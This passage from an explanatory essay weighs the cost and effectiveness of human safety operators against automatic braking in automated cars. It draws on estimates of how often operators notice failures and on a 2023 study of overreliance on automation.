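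Suppose an operator costs $40 an hour. In the original car, each harm the operator prevents costs about $700,000. After the automation improves, it costs more than $16 million. If the same money could buy automatic braking that prevents half of all harms, the better choice would change:

| | Original automation | Failures ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the operator prevents per million hours | 57 | 2.4 |
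| Harms automatic braking prevents per million hours | 50 | 5 |

The calculation is different for private motorists, who are in the car anyway, so automatic braking adds to the protection they provide. If it prevented half of the 43 harms the original car's driver misses, there would be about 22 fewer harms. The gain would be smaller if the driver and the brakes missed the same hazards, or if the driver relied on the brakes and watched less carefully. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested for this kind of reliance by asking people to inspect circuit boards that a robot had already checked. Gizmodo reported that participants found fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had gone first.

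A company choosing between an operator and automatic braking would learn most from measuring how often the operator notices real failures. If the other two links each work 90% of the time, the operator prevents more than half of harms only by noticing more than 62% of failures (0.5/0.81). The earlier estimates for a driver whose car fails once in 180 hours were 57% to 71% using most laboratory corrections and 21% using the airport security game. These fall on both sides of 62%, so they don't settle the choice.

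The surprise test of 100 drivers described earlier has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a result of 30% would settle the comparison with automatic braking, but a result of 60% would not. Measuring takeover time more precisely would help much less, because if the operator notices only 30% of failures, even perfect scores on the other two links would leave P at 0.3, well below the 0.5 for automatic braking.

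The company should test the braking just as carefully, because Ford's automatic emergency braking did not engage in San Antonio. If braking prevented only 20% of harms in realistic tests, an operator who noticed 30% of failures would still be a slightly better choice.
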